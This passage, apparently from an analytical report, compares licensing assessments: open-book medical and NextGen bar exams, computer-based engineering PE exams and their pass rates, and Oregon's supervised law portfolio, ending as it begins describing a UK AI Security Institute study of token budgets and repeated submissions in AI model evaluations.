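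McDonald told the same meeting that ABIM could make responsible use of AI part of the assessment once such use is essential to standard practice.

### For and against open-book licensing exams

All of this concerns doctors who are already licensed. In *Exploring the role of open book high-stakes examinations in 2021 and beyond*, Cummings (2022) argues for adding open-book parts to Canada's licensing and certification exams as well. No doctor can remember everything they need, and good doctors routinely use risk calculators, dosing tools and treatment guidelines. Canada's objectives for its licensing exams include finding information in appropriate sources and using it in patient care, which a closed-book exam can hardly test. Cummings suggests that examiners could also watch a candidate consult a reference in front of an actor playing a patient, and judge whether doing so helps or harms the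 conversation.

Cummings also lists several problems:

- Some candidates know a reference better than others or have better access to it, so their scores may reflect something other than medical competence.
- Boards need new questions, and the exams take longer.
- Candidates need online resources but must not contact other people.

Cummings says one advantage of written open-book exams is that they need no proctoring. That argument is much weaker now, because an unsupervised candidate can give the whole question to an AI model.

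The research gives neither side much support. Cummings describes a 2016 review by Durning and colleagues, who screened about 4,000 papers and found 37 suitable studies. Only nine of these were about medical students or doctors, and only two concerned high-stakes exams. Durning and colleagues found no good reason to use only one format. In some of the studies, students had studied longer for closed-book exams and scored higher on them. In the ABIM trial, 43% of the physicians surveyed said they would spend less time preparing for an open-book exam. If studying for an exam makes people better doctors, less preparation is a disadvantage of open-book exams, and it would not show up in measures of how well the exam separates stronger candidates from weaker ones.

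Cummings cites several studies in which exam scores predicted how well doctors later practised, but Canada's exams have historically been closed-book. A board that switched completely to open-book exams could not assume that the new scores would predict practice equally well. Cummings wants to keep closed-book exams alongside the open-book parts, which largely avoids this problem.

### Memory and supplied law in the NextGen bar exam

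The new American bar exam combines the two formats. The National Conference of Bar Examiners (NCBE), a non-profit that writes exam content for most US jurisdictions, designed it to replace the Uniform Bar Exam by July 2028. Candidates take the nine-hour exam at supervised sites over a day and a half. They work on their own laptops in a secure browser, which shows any documents they need in tabs.

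NCBE's *Official Examinees' Guide to the NextGen UBE* (2025) sets out what bar candidates must remember. The exam covers eight core subjects, such as contracts, evidence and criminal law, and NCBE marks some topics within them with a star.

| Area of law | What the exam supplies | What candidates need from memory |
|---|---|---|
| Starred topics, including some rules of professional conduct | Nothing | The law itself |
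| Other topics in the core subjects | Legal materials for some questions, nothing for others | Enough to recognise that the topic matters to the case |
| Areas outside the core subjects | Statutes, regulations or court decisions | Nothing about that area |

The rule for unstarred topics resembles legal practice, where lawyers can look up the details of a law, but only after noticing that it might apply. Outside the core subjects, NCBE wants to test skills such as research, drafting and advising a client, so it supplies the law and candidates don't need to have studied that area.

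Multiple-choice questions on the core subjects make up 49% of the 2026 bar exam score. Another 30% comes from three hour-long tasks, each with a case file and a small library of legal sources. The remaining 21% comes from sets of questions about a shared scenario, which may also include legal materials. Candidates therefore receive legal sources for at least 30% of the exam, and perhaps for about half.

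### The first results

In July 2026, 2,640 candidates in ten jurisdictions completed the first NextGen exam, according to NCBE's *Ten Jurisdictions Complete the Inaugural Administration of the NextGen Uniform Bar Examination* (2026). Another 647 candidates in Washington State could not take it because of a technical failure at the venue. Washington offered a replacement exam in September, scored on the same scale.

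NCBE's *Bar Exam Pass Rates by Jurisdiction* (2026) allows a comparison with the previous July, when the same states still used the old exam. These are the six states that gave the new one:

| State | All candidates, 2025 | All candidates, 2026 | Repeaters, 2025 | Repeaters, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Connecticut | 58% | 63% | 27% | 38% |
| Idaho | 81% | 80% | 54% | not reported |
| Maryland | 63% | 69% | 26% | 40% |
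| Missouri | 79% | 77% | 34% | 34% |
| Oregon | 75% | 80% | 28% | 44% |
| Washington | 72% | 74% | 22% | 52% |

Pass rates rose in four of the six jurisdictions but fell in 28 of the 33 jurisdictions that used the old Uniform Bar Exam in both years and reported their results. The pass marks also changed, so this difference doesn't show that supplying the law makes the exam easier to pass. NCBE (2025) had recommended a mark between 610 and 620 on the new scale, and each state chose its own. Washington and Connecticut had the same pass mark in 2025, but in 2026 Connecticut required 616 and Washington 610, so at least one of them must have changed its standard.

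The gains among repeaters fit both explanations. People who had failed an exam that relied more on memory may do better when they can read the law. But many of them had probably failed narrowly, so a more lenient pass mark would also help them most.

Pass rates don't show how well the exam measures competence. In May 2026, NCBE concluded from its own test data that the exam worked as expected under real-world conditions (NCBE, 2026), but it was evaluating an exam it had developed. Candidates get a single composite score, with no separate scores for different types of question, according to NCBE's magazine, The Bar Examiner (2026). A licensing authority therefore can't tell from the score whether a candidate's excellent memory made up for weak work with the supplied law, or the reverse.

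### How often candidates may retake the bar exam

Bar examiners offer the exam twice a year. The highest court in each jurisdiction controls who may practise there, and no national rule limits the number of attempts. California and New York let candidates try as often as they like, while some other states cap attempts or require special permission after several failures. Oregon also licenses some lawyers on a portfolio of supervised work instead of an exam.

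In July 2026, 14% of repeaters passed the California bar exam, compared with 65% of first-time candidates. But a candidate who learned nothing between attempts and had a 14% chance each time would still have a 78% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts, which would take five years.

Some candidates who fail don't need to retake the exam, because they can transfer their score to a state with a lower pass mark. For example, a score of 612 on the NextGen exam fails in Connecticut but passes in Missouri.

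### Three policies on resources

An examiner can forbid resources, supply a fixed set, or allow almost anything. Each policy supports a different claim about those who pass and leads to different mistakes:

| Policy | What a pass is evidence of | Possible false pass | Possible false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forbid resources | Knowledge without help | Someone who has memorised a lot but can't find or judge new information | Someone who forgot a detail they would always look up |
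| Supply a fixed set | Ability to use the given material | Someone who would never have found the right material alone | Someone who works well with other references but not this one |
| Allow almost anything | Ability to get answers with the tools available | Someone whose AI tool did all the work | Someone competent who has poorer tools or less practice with them |

Forbidding resources makes most sense for knowledge that people need immediately or need in order to notice a problem. For everything else, a fixed set of resources puts all candidates under the same conditions. Engineering boards have also chosen this approach, allowing a single handbook. A fixed set is less realistic than open access, but the results are easier to interpret.

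With open access, what a pass means also changes as the tools improve. Doctors who joined ABIM's assessment at the start of 2022 answered their first questions before ChatGPT existed. By the end of 2026 they could consult far stronger AI models, yet ABIM will combine all five years into one decision. ABIM could raise the pass mark because AI makes the questions easier, but the new mark would be too harsh on doctors who never used AI and too lenient on those who used it for everything.

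Evaluators deciding whether to give a model web access can make the test realistic by choosing as someone misusing the model would. A closed-book test of a dangerous capability could therefore give false reassurance, even if it measured the model's own knowledge perfectly.

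## Professional engineers: one supplied handbook and years of supervised work

Engineering boards in the United States give every exam candidate the same reference material and require years of supervised work. The exam result is therefore only part of what a board knows when it decides whether to license someone.

### From degree to licence

Each state sets its own licensing rules. The state boards belong to the National Council of Examiners for Engineering and Surveying (NCEES), which writes the exams and a model law for states to adopt. The model law, partly reprinted in proposals for the NCEES annual meeting (NCEES, 2026), requires applicants to have good character, suitable education and experience, and five references, and to pass the exams.

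A typical candidate earns an accredited engineering degree and takes the 110-question Fundamentals of Engineering (FE) exam around graduation. After about four years of work, the candidate takes the Principles and Practice of Engineering (PE) exam in a speciality such as chemical or civil engineering. Most versions of the PE exam have 80 or 85 questions and last at least eight hours.

New York's regulations, published by Justia, require an accredited or equivalent degree and at least four years of professional engineering work. NCEES's model language for structural engineers requires four years of work after a bachelor's degree, three with a relevant master's and two with a doctorate. In 2025 NCEES also approved model language that adds two years for people with engineering technology degrees.

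### From a shelf of books to a searchable PDF

Candidates brought their own books to the PE exams when the exams were on paper, but this ended as NCEES moved its exams to computers. The FE exam moved in 2014, the first PE exams in 2018, civil engineering in 2022 and structural engineering in 2024, according to *Engineering Forum* (Nogle, 2025), a set of slides for NCEES's annual meeting.

NCEES's *Examinee Guide* (2026) allows candidates to bring a calculator but no books or notes. A 24-inch monitor shows the questions and a searchable handbook. Some exams also include design standards, the technical codes that engineers must follow. Candidates can study the handbook beforehand, and NCEES's *Manual of Policy and Position Statements* (2025) requires its release at least three months before an exam.

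The main reason for the change was security. In *What in the World Is Going On With the New Computer-Based Structural Exam?*, Josephson (2024) wrote that personal references would never again go into or out of the exam room. Anyone who carries books out of an exam can carry questions out too, and NCEES reuses its questions. In its larger exams, each candidate gets a different but statistically equivalent set from a common pool.

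A supplied handbook also makes conditions more equal, since nobody gains from owning a bigger library. But engineers who have learned over years where to find things in their own books lose that advantage when they have to search an unfamiliar PDF. Practising with the handbook helps, but copyright prevents NCEES from giving candidates the design standards in the digital form used in the exam.

Candidates can revise their answers, but about halfway through the exam they have to submit what they have done, and they can't return to those questions after the break. Josephson notes that the paper structural exam had the same restriction.

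### The structural exam goes digital

The structural exam's move to computers was the most disputed. Fifteen US jurisdictions license structural engineers separately, and twelve of them allow only those engineers to design some or all structures. The restricted structures often include hospitals and tall buildings, so passing an unqualified candidate could do serious harm.

The exam has two components, one on vertical forces, such as a building's weight, and one on lateral forces, such as wind and earthquakes. Each component has a breadth section, with multiple-choice questions about buildings and bridges, and a depth section, with longer scenarios about either buildings or bridges. When the exam was given on paper, it took 16 hours over two days, and candidates got one combined result for each component. Since April 2024 it has taken at least 21 hours over four days, and candidates must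 pass each of the four sections separately.

These are the first-time pass rates since then, with the number of candidates. They come from Nogle and from the exam's web page, NCEES's *Structural*, including its 2024 version. The middle column includes the candidates in the first. Breadth sections run all year, so their latest figures cover January to June 2026.

| Section | First results, 2024 | April 2024 to June 2025 | Latest results, 2026 |
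|---|---|---|---|
| Vertical breadth | 51% of 279 | 46% of 742 | 44% of 209 |
| Lateral breadth | 45% of 197 | 45% of 510 | 45% of 167 |
| Vertical depth, buildings | 14% of 281 | 13% of 634 | 54% of 188 |
| Lateral depth, buildings | 16% of 198 | 18% of 447 | 63% of 131 |
| Vertical depth, bridges | 28% of 39 | 32% of 93 | 37% of 46 |
| Lateral depth, bridges | 48% of 61 | 48% of 119 | 63% of 32 |

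Josephson wrote that the new breadth pass rates, which he put at around 50%, were slightly higher than the combined rates on the paper exam, while the depth rates were lower. That puts the paper rates a little under 50%. But candidates must now pass breadth and depth separately to complete a component. Of the first-time candidates who took vertical depth for buildings in April 2024, at most 14% can have completed the vertical component. By that comparison, the rate fell from a little under 50% to 14% or less.

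### Explanations for the fall

Candidates blamed the software and the clock. They told Josephson's colleagues that the references were slow, that some had no bookmarks, that only one window could be open at a time and that they ran out of time. The Structural Engineering Licensure Coalition, which Josephson chaired, later argued that the exam tested skill at navigating documents in poor conditions instead of engineering competence. If so, the exam was producing false fails. (In a dangerous-capability evaluation, equally clumsy tools could make a model look safe.)

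*Read.Watch.Listen*, a newsletter article from the National Council of Structural Engineers Associations (NCSEA), adds complaints about ambiguous questions and the materials candidates get for writing out their work. It also reports that the Washington and Illinois licensing boards jointly asked NCEES to set up a task force.

NCEES replied at its 2025 meeting that the test centres use the same equipment for all their clients, and that opening one reference at a time prevents delays in displaying large files. It agreed to add an hour to each depth section from April 2026. A panel had set the standard of competence, and NCEES adjusts later versions of the exam to keep to it. It therefore expected pass rates to stay stable until it set a new standard, which it planned to do for the revised exam in April 2027.

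The supplied references were one of many changes. Candidates used to work the depth problems with pencil and paper, but now they had to fill in blanks, mark drawings or select every correct option, with no partial credit. A strong breadth score could no longer make up for weakness in depth. Josephson adds that the old results didn't show how hard each section was, so nobody can tell whether the depth problems themselves became harder.

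The candidates changed too. NCEES listed no repeaters for the first computer exam, so people who had failed on paper presumably counted as first-time candidates. Other candidates had already passed one component on paper and needed only the other. The randomised trial in internal medicine changed only the reference and the time limit, so its results are much easier to interpret.

The computer and its references can't be the whole explanation. Breadth candidates used the same test centres and on-screen references, and about half of them passed. Bridge candidates had the same five hours for their depth sections as building candidates and did much better, though there were few of them. The computer and its references may still have mattered more in depth problems about buildings.

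The civil engineering exams went through the same change in 2022, with much smaller effects. An undated NCEES table, compiled while the civil exams were still on paper, allows a rough comparison with 2024. The structural speciality here is part of the civil exam, not the separate structural exam.

| Civil speciality | First-time, paper | First-time, 2024 | Repeaters, paper | Repeaters, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
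| Construction | 57% | 57% | 23% | 40% |
| Geotechnical | 65% | 60% | 24% | 39% |
| Structural | 70% | 57% | 30% | 42% |
| Transportation | 65% | 61% | 32% | 41% |

Across these four specialities, the first-time pass rate fell from about 65% to 59%, while the repeat pass rate rose from about 28% to 41%. The two sets of figures are years apart, and other things changed in that time. Still, if losing their own books were enough to make most candidates fail, that effect should have appeared here too.

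### The recovery in 2026

With the extra hour, the first-time pass rate for buildings rose to 54% in vertical depth and 63% in lateral depth. If candidates' scores follow a normal distribution, the average candidate gained about 1.2 to 1.3 standard deviations relative to the pass mark. That is a large gain for 20% more time, but it is possible if many candidates had been leaving questions unanswered.

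Growing familiarity with the format doesn't explain the timing very well. Subtracting the April 2024 results from Nogle's totals gives first-time rates of about 13% and 19% for the next two exams combined, hardly any improvement. The breadth rates stayed flat, so candidates didn't improve across the board either.

Perhaps the candidates who still attempted the depth sections were better prepared. *Big Changes in SE Exam Are a Big Concern*, a 2022 editorial in Structure magazine, predicted that fewer people would take the new exam, and by April 2026 the number of first-time candidates in each buildings section had fallen by a third. The pass mark may also have changed. NCEES still describes the depth results as needing "standard setting evaluations", and its web page doesn't explain the new rates. The October 2025 exam, the last with the old time limit, would be a useful comparison, but the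 page shows only the latest results.

In April 2026, repeaters did better than first-time candidates on buildings, passing 68% of the time in vertical depth and 73% in lateral depth. In the civil exams, as in most others, repeaters do worse. A plausible reason for the difference is that an exam that fails 86% of candidates fails many good ones, who were now retaking it. That would support the complaint about false fails. But the repeaters had also had more time to study, and a more lenient pass mark would have helped those who had narrowly failed.

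To find out whether the exam was too harsh before or is too lenient now, NCEES would need an independent measure of candidates' competence. An easier experiment would be to give randomly chosen candidates the extra hour or a second window, keeping the questions and pass mark the same.

### Three attempts a year, and stricter state limits

NCEES lets candidates take an exam once per calendar quarter and no more than three times in any 12 months, with no lifetime limit. Someone who fails in late March can therefore try again in April. However, NCEES offers the structural depth sections only twice a year, and some of the smaller PE exams only once. People who pass may not retake the exam unless a board requires it.

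Examinees who fail get a report on their performance in each major topic, which should help them study. NCEES holds them to the same standard when they retake the exam, whereas some researchers have proposed raising the pass mark for repeat attempts at medical exams.

States can set stricter limits than NCEES. Section 1380.260 of the Illinois Administrative Code adopts the NCEES limit, but section 133.67 of the Texas Administrative Code allows three attempts at the PE exam in the four years after a candidate first takes it. Further attempts require additional experience or education and the board's approval. In New Hampshire, a candidate who has failed three times in a row can lose their application. Section Eng 304.02 of the New Hampshire Administrative Code lets them ask for a hearing or submit a new application before a fourth attempt.

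These limits make a large difference to candidates who don't improve. Someone with a 20% chance of passing each time has a 49% chance of passing within three attempts. The NCEES rule alone would allow 12 attempts in four years, which would raise the chance to 93% and cost up to $4,800 in exam fees.

The Texas rule seems better designed than a permanent ban because it requires candidates to do something that could make them more competent. It therefore avoids the fault that a court found in Georgia's limit for teachers. But extra experience doesn't guarantee that candidates will learn what they were missing.

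### What supervised work can show

A computer can mark exam answers right or wrong. On real projects, engineers also have to notice when a drawing rests on a bad assumption, ask for help in time and tell a client that a cheaper design isn't safe. A supervisor can watch how someone handles these situations over several years.

The Iowa Legislature's *193C.4.1* (2025) requires that during this experience candidates apply technical skills, exercise professional judgment and ethics, review other people's work, and learn the obligations of "responsible charge", which means taking responsibility for engineering work. Supervisors' references must verify at least four years of this experience.

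Boards look for progressive experience, in which the work becomes more demanding, rather than just time in a job. Under NCEES's model rules, a sales job can count only if it required the candidate to apply engineering principles. NCEES also recommends a common format for reporting experience, so boards can compare people with different backgrounds.

Unlike exams, references depend on supervisors, who may want to help a colleague or may have low standards. Nobody adjusts for differences between supervisors as NCEES does for differences between versions of an exam. Medical residency defines the levels of supervision more precisely than engineering does.

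Requiring both kinds of evidence reduces false passes but increases false fails. Suppose that the exam and the references each pass 20% of unqualified candidates and reject 10% of qualified ones. If their errors are independent, only 4% of unqualified candidates pass both, but 19% of qualified candidates fail at least one. Some of the qualified candidates who failed the exam can pass on a retake.

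### Taking the exam before finishing the experience

Some states don't make candidates wait four years to take the PE exam. Texas admits people it has certified as engineers-in-training, and Florida's engineering board, FBPE, lets candidates register once they have passed the FE exam. Candidates still need the required experience to get a licence.

The case for this is that the exam and the experience provide different evidence, so a board can collect it in either order. Recent graduates may remember more theory and have fewer family commitments. Those who fail can retake the exam while they gain experience, without delaying their licence.

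On the other hand, NCEES has described the PE exam as designed for engineers with at least four years of work experience. People who take it earlier may fail because they haven't yet learned what the job would teach them. Those who pass early have met the same standard as everyone else, but the board has to rely on their supervisors to know what they learned afterwards. Starting early is also riskier in Texas, where the first attempt starts the four-year period and uses one of the three attempts.

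## Oregon's law portfolio: revised work in place of an exam

Oregon lets law graduates qualify through supervised work instead of the bar exam, whereas engineering boards require both supervised work and an exam. State examiners must approve a portfolio of what the graduates produce. The Oregon Supreme Court approved this route, the Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination, in November 2023, and it opened in May 2024.

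Bar exam candidates work alone, under a time limit, on questions they have never seen. Portfolio candidates choose which pieces to submit, usually wrote them for real clients, and may have revised them many times with help from colleagues. The portfolio process is much closer to legal practice, but it makes it harder for examiners to tell whose competence they are judging.

### What candidates have to complete

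A candidate needs a law degree, an employer and a supervising attorney. The Oregon State Bar, which regulates the state's lawyers, then checks the candidate's character and issues a provisional licence to practise under supervision. The main requirements, according to the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Handbook for Provisional Licensees* (2026), are:

- 675 hours of work
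- eight pieces of legal writing, at least three of them 1,500 words or longer
- two client interactions, such as an interview or a counselling session
- two negotiations

Candidates also attend training and show that they understand professional ethics, either by passing a separate exam or by writing ten journal entries.

The hours alone prove little, so the decision to license someone rests mostly on the graded work. Rotter explains in *Embracing a new pathway to attorney licensure* that 675 hours is about as long as most people spend studying for the bar exam. It amounts to 17 weeks of full-time work, whereas engineers typically need four years.

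### How examiners grade the work

The Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Regulations for Portfolio Submission and Grading* (2025) provide for at least four grading sessions a year. Examiners start each session by scoring sample pieces to align their standards. Two examiners then grade each written piece where reasonably possible. They know the candidate only by a number, and candidates remove names and other identifying details from their work.

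Candidates must take part in at least two sessions. After 350 hours they must submit a "halfway portfolio" of at least three pieces, so that they get feedback before they try to finish. These pieces don't have to pass.

Examiners score the work using the Oregon State Bar's published *Examiner Rubrics* (2024). The rubric for memos, motions and letters has nine elements, including whether the writer identified the legal issues, stated the law correctly and applied it to the facts. A piece is "qualified" only if every applicable element reaches minimum competence. A single misstated legal principle is enough to fail a piece, even if its organisation is excellent.

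This rule is demanding even for good candidates. If a candidate has a 98% chance of reaching the standard on each of the nine elements, and the elements are independent, each piece has an 83% chance of qualifying, but the chance that all eight qualify at the first try is 23%. Without a way to replace failed pieces, the programme would turn away most such candidates.

Examiners never see the client interactions and negotiations themselves. The supervisor observes the conversation, or reads it if it was in writing, and fills in a rubric. The candidate adds a written reflection. An examiner uses these two documents to decide whether they would let the candidate handle such a conversation unsupervised. The programme borrowed this kind of question from medical training.

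### What happens to work that fails

Candidates can revise a piece as often as they like before they submit it. What they can do afterwards depends on what was wrong:

| Outcome | Typical reason | What the candidate may do |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified | Every applicable element meets the standard | Keep the result |
| Not qualified | The work falls below the standard | Submit a new piece |
| Rejected | The piece contains too little legal analysis to grade | Submit a new piece |
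| Deferred | The candidate left in a client's name or omitted information about conflicts of interest | Correct the same piece and send it back |

The programme's original rules, in the Oregon State Bar's *The Oregon Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination*, require any replacement for a failed piece to be new work, not a revision. The Oregon State Bar's *Oregon Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination Grader Feedback on Writings* (2024) extends this to rejected work. Once a piece has received any feedback from graders, the candidate can't submit it again.

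The programme allows candidates to try again with a new piece but not to resubmit failed work. This seems sensible. Examiners tell candidates what was wrong, so a corrected version would partly show that they can follow instructions, whereas a new piece shows whether they learned something they can use elsewhere.

Deferral is more lenient because it has nothing to do with legal competence, but it can still delay a candidate by months. According to the Oregon State Bar's *October SPPE Grading Information* (2025), staff had too many submissions to check for small errors before the October 2025 session. Candidates with deferred work had to wait for the first session of 2026.

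The Bar found that such flaws were especially common when candidates submitted all twelve pieces at once. Since January 2026, the Oregon State Bar's *New Submission Grading System* (2025) has limited a candidate's first submission to six pieces. It also replaced fixed deadlines with rolling submission, so a candidate who corrects a piece quickly may still get it graded in the same session.

### Unlimited replacements

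Candidates may keep replacing failed pieces, and the original rules set no limit on the number of final portfolios. The exam that the portfolio replaces has no limit on attempts either (NCBE, 2025). An earlier programme, open only to people who had taken Oregon's February 2022 bar exam, was stricter. It required significantly more hours and removed candidates who had submitted work too many times, according to the Oregon State Bar's *Supervised Practice Portfolio Examination (SPPE) Supervising Attorney and Employer FAQ*.

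Two rules slow candidates down. All the graded work must have qualified within three years of the final portfolio, so early successes eventually expire. Candidates also may not submit more pieces than they still need, so someone with seven qualified writings can submit only one more. The Bar justifies this limit as a way to save graders' time, but it also reduces the role of luck. If each piece had a 50% chance of qualifying, submitting two at once would raise the chance of success in that session to 75%.

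The table shows the chance of getting all eight writings qualified if candidates learn nothing between sessions, submit six writings the first time, and fill every open place after that.

| Chance that each piece qualifies | 2 sessions (the minimum) | 4 sessions (about a year) | 12 sessions (about three years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 76% | 99.7% | over 99.9% |
| 50% | 4% | 52% | 99.8% |
| 20% | under 0.1% | 1% | 55% |

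Strong candidates finish quickly and hardly any fail in the end, so the system is good at avoiding false fails. It is worse at stopping weak candidates who keep trying. Someone whose work falls short four times out of five would still have a better than even chance of completing the written part within three years.

The bottom row understates how well real candidates would do, since they get feedback after each session and practise law in between. Many employers would also lose patience with someone who needed about 40 submissions to pass eight. But under the original rules, once a candidate submits a replacement, the Bar removes the failed piece and its score from their record, so a portfolio with eight passes in eight attempts looks the same as one with eight in 40. The USMLE's transcript lists every attempt, and McManus and Ludka's data on British doctors suggest that early failures remain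 informative after someone has passed.

The Bar keeps anonymous copies of failed work. Under the original rules, it compares a random sample of them with qualified work at least once a year to see whether examiners are consistent. It also rereads several completed portfolios to judge whether each, as a whole, shows minimum competence. The Bar could learn from these checks that the standard is too low, but not which lawyers needed many attempts.

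Candidates also produce many documents over several months and submit the ones they think are best, so the portfolio shows that they can do competent work but not how often they do it. No record of failures would capture this selection effect.

### How much help a candidate may have

Oregon requires candidates to disclose outside help with their work but doesn't ban it. A ban would have made most real work ineligible, because lawyers routinely edit one another's drafts and supervisors have to review whatever goes out under their responsibility.

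Each piece comes with a cover sheet on which the candidate describes the context, the research, any input from other lawyers and any use of AI. The supervisor must then attest that the piece still reflects enough of the candidate's own research, analysis and writing for examiners to judge the candidate by it. If the supervisor can't, the candidate must submit a different piece.

The handbook sets no fixed limit on how much a supervisor may edit. It says only that a minimally competent lawyer must be able to produce writing that is primarily their own. A percentage limit would be easier to enforce, but it wouldn't measure how much the supervisor contributed to the legal reasoning. A supervisor could rewrite half the sentences for style without changing the reasoning, or supply the decisive argument in one line.

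Anyone who knowingly takes unreasonable credit for other people's work risks losing the provisional licence.

### Foundation documents

If a candidate bases a piece on a template, a colleague's document, a website or an AI draft, they must upload the relevant parts of the source as a "foundation document" and highlight what they changed or added, so that examiners can compare the piece with its source. Only the candidate's own words count towards the 1,500-word minimum, and the original rules forbid using the same template or AI text for more than one piece.

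Candidates cite statutes and court opinions but don't have to upload them. They also don't have to upload a template that supplied only the layout. The same applies to their own earlier writing, unless it is already in the portfolio.

Borrowing from an existing document doesn't lower the grade. Examiners assess both the candidate's choice of source and how well they adapted it, and they can fail a contract if the candidate should have started from a suitable template but didn't. According to the handbook, graders are sometimes suspicious when a routine document has no foundation document. Few lawyers write routine documents from scratch, so the candidate may have left something out.

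Examiners can see what a template contributed much more clearly than what a supervisor did, because they see the template itself but only a description on the cover sheet of a supervisor's or colleague's editing suggestions. Similarly, a candidate who starts from an AI draft has to upload it. One who writes a rough draft and asks an AI model to improve it must disclose this, but it is less clear that they need to upload the model's version. The two candidates could submit equally polished documents that owe equally much to AI.

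### An invented example

Suppose a candidate defending a tenant against eviction asks an AI model to draft a motion to dismiss. The candidate deletes 500 words of the 1,400-word draft and writes 700 new ones, most of which apply the law to what the landlord did. The supervisor suggests putting the strongest argument first and corrects a date.

Only the candidate's 700 words of the 1,600-word final motion count, so it can't be one of the three long pieces, but it can be one of the other five. The candidate uploads the AI draft, highlights the 700 words, and describes the supervisor's suggestions on the cover sheet. The supervisor can reasonably attest that the piece shows the candidate's competence. That attestation would be much harder to justify if the supervisor had written the section applying the law to the facts.

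An examiner checks the cited law and finds that the motion misstates how much notice the landlord had to give. The mistake came from the AI draft, and neither the candidate nor the supervisor noticed it. The motion is not qualified, because candidates are responsible for everything they submit. The candidate can't correct the motion and resubmit it, so they submit a memo from another case at the next session. If the only problem had been the tenant's street address, the Bar would have deferred the motion, and the candidate could have removed the address and resubmitted it.

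### Results so far

In the programme's first year, candidates took at least seven months from application to get a licence, and the average was 11 months. If that average covers only people who finished within the year, it excludes slower candidates, so the typical time may be longer. Grading probably causes more of the delay than the work does. Every candidate so far has exceeded 675 hours while trying to complete the other requirements.

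In 2025, 49 lawyers joined the Oregon bar through the portfolio and 311 through the bar exam, according to the Oregon State Bar's *Justice for the People*. By that count, about one in seven of these lawyers used the portfolio. *The Bar Examiner* reports 44 portfolio admissions.

None of these figures is a pass rate, which would be hard to define because a portfolio candidate whose work keeps falling short hasn't finished yet, whereas someone who fails the bar exam has a definite result. A useful report would show how many of the people who started in a given year had a licence, were still trying or had given up.

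It is also too early to say whether portfolio lawyers serve clients as well as other lawyers do. If 1 in 100 new lawyers faced discipline in their first few years, the expected number among the 49 portfolio lawyers would be about 0.5. Even double that rate would be impossible to detect in a group that small.

Pampena (2026), in *New Pathways to Practice*, describes Bayley Rea, who failed the bar exam after studying for it in intensive care rooms while her father was being treated there. She then completed the portfolio in about seven months at a small-town firm, which hired her. The exam may have failed a competent candidate because of her circumstances, or she may have learned a good deal in those seven months. But her record would look the same if the portfolio had wrongly passed her, so cases like this can't settle which route is more accurate.

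### Comparing work from different offices

NCBE and NCEES adjust their exam scores for differences in difficulty between versions. Nobody can do that for portfolios, because one candidate may submit wills and another criminal motions. Candidates whose employers have varied and interesting cases also have more good pieces to choose from.

The programme says that all competent legal work shares certain features, which its rubrics describe. Several examiners assess each candidate over time, though some may not know the candidate's field. They rely partly on the supervisor's attestation that the legal analysis is correct, and they check the cited authorities themselves. They may check more authorities if the candidate's only research was a Google search.

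This reply covers the quality of a document better than its difficulty. A correct memo can satisfy every element of the rubric whether the question it answers is simple or hard. The programme already has an "issue bank" of writing tasks, intended as a last resort for candidates who can't find enough suitable work. If every candidate completed the same one or two tasks, examiners could compare offices directly, though the portfolio would become a little more like an exam.

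A portfolio can also cover a narrow range of law. Its eight writings must deal with different legal issues, but the Bar's handbook allows a prosecutor or defence lawyer to submit eight documents on different questions about the Fourth Amendment, which restricts searches and seizures. The resulting licence still covers every area of law. Candidates must have passed courses in eight core subjects, including contracts and property, and they take 15 hours of practice overviews. For most of those subjects, the state therefore relies on law schools, whose standards vary.

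### Supervisors who want the candidate to pass

A supervisor may have good reasons to want a candidate licensed. Rea's supervisor, Molly Tucker Hasenbank, told Pampena that her area struggles to attract lawyers, and Rea had offered the firm a chance to try her out before hiring her. Minutes from the Oregon State Bar (2023) show that members of the public had already raised the issue of supervisors' incentives and family ties that year. The original rules barred a candidate's parents, children and siblings from supervising, and later guidance added current and former spouses and partners.

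Supervisors also have reasons to be strict. They are professionally responsible for the candidate's work, and if someone files a complaint against the candidate, the original rules require the Bar to name the supervisor as well. A firm that plans to keep the candidate also has reason to make sure they are competent. But these pressures are weaker for a supervisor who expects the candidate to leave, or who wants to do a friend a favour.

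The conflict of interest matters most for the client interactions and negotiations, which make up four of the twelve graded pieces. Examiners can read a memo and disagree with the supervisor about it, but for these four they have only the accounts of the candidate and the supervisor, who may both want a pass. A recording would provide independent evidence but threaten client confidentiality. Examiners could avoid that problem by watching a sample of the simulated client interviews that the Bar arranges for candidates without suitable work.

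Another weakness of negotiations is that some candidates have to contrive them. Rea found it awkward to do this with much more experienced lawyers. The programme has since broadened the requirement to include mediations, settlement conferences and some arbitrations.

Supervision also takes a lot of time. Tucker Hasenbank compared it to carrying one and a half times her usual caseload, although it got easier as Rea learned. By the end of 2025, the programme had 211 registered supervising attorneys and 182 approved employers. But the Bar keeps no directory of lawyers willing to supervise, and a capable graduate who can't find one has to take the exam.

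### A licence that is harder to take elsewhere

A completed portfolio, unlike a bar exam score, leads to a licence only in Oregon. After a few years of practice, many lawyers can join another state's bar without taking its exam. According to the handbook, eight states don't allow this, and 14 allow it only for lawyers who have passed a "written bar examination". Oregon's Supreme Court has held that the portfolio counts as an examination under Oregon law, but no lawyer has yet tested whether those 14 states would accept it as a written bar examination. In the remaining states, qualifying by portfolio should make no difference.

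The Bar says that portfolio results may become transferable if other states adopt similar programmes, and in 2025 it advised Washington, New Mexico and Minnesota on new routes to a licence. If those states did so, they would have to decide whether to trust Oregon's examiners and the judgement of supervisors they have never met.

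## The UK AI Security Institute's study of token budgets and repeated submissions

Oregon's bar examiners tell candidates why a piece of work failed but refuse to grade a corrected version. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) let AI models submit up to 999 answers in one run, usually with a far larger token budget than normal. Tokens are the fragments of text that models read and write, and the researchers use them to measure inference compute, the computing power a model uses while it works on a task. The researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models. They wanted to know how much of a low score comes from the limits of the test and how much from the model.

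### How the experiment worked

The main experiment covered six models released between May 2025 and March 2026: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. Stronger models have since replaced them, so the changes in their scores matter more here than the scores themselves. Each model attempted five benchmarks:

- TerminalBench, 86 tasks on a computer's command line
- SWE-Bench Pro, 100 problems from real software projects
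- FrontierMath, 12 very hard mathematics problems
- Humanity's Last Exam, 100 expert-level questions from many fields
- HealthBench, 100 difficult medical conversations, which an AI model grades against criteria written by physicians

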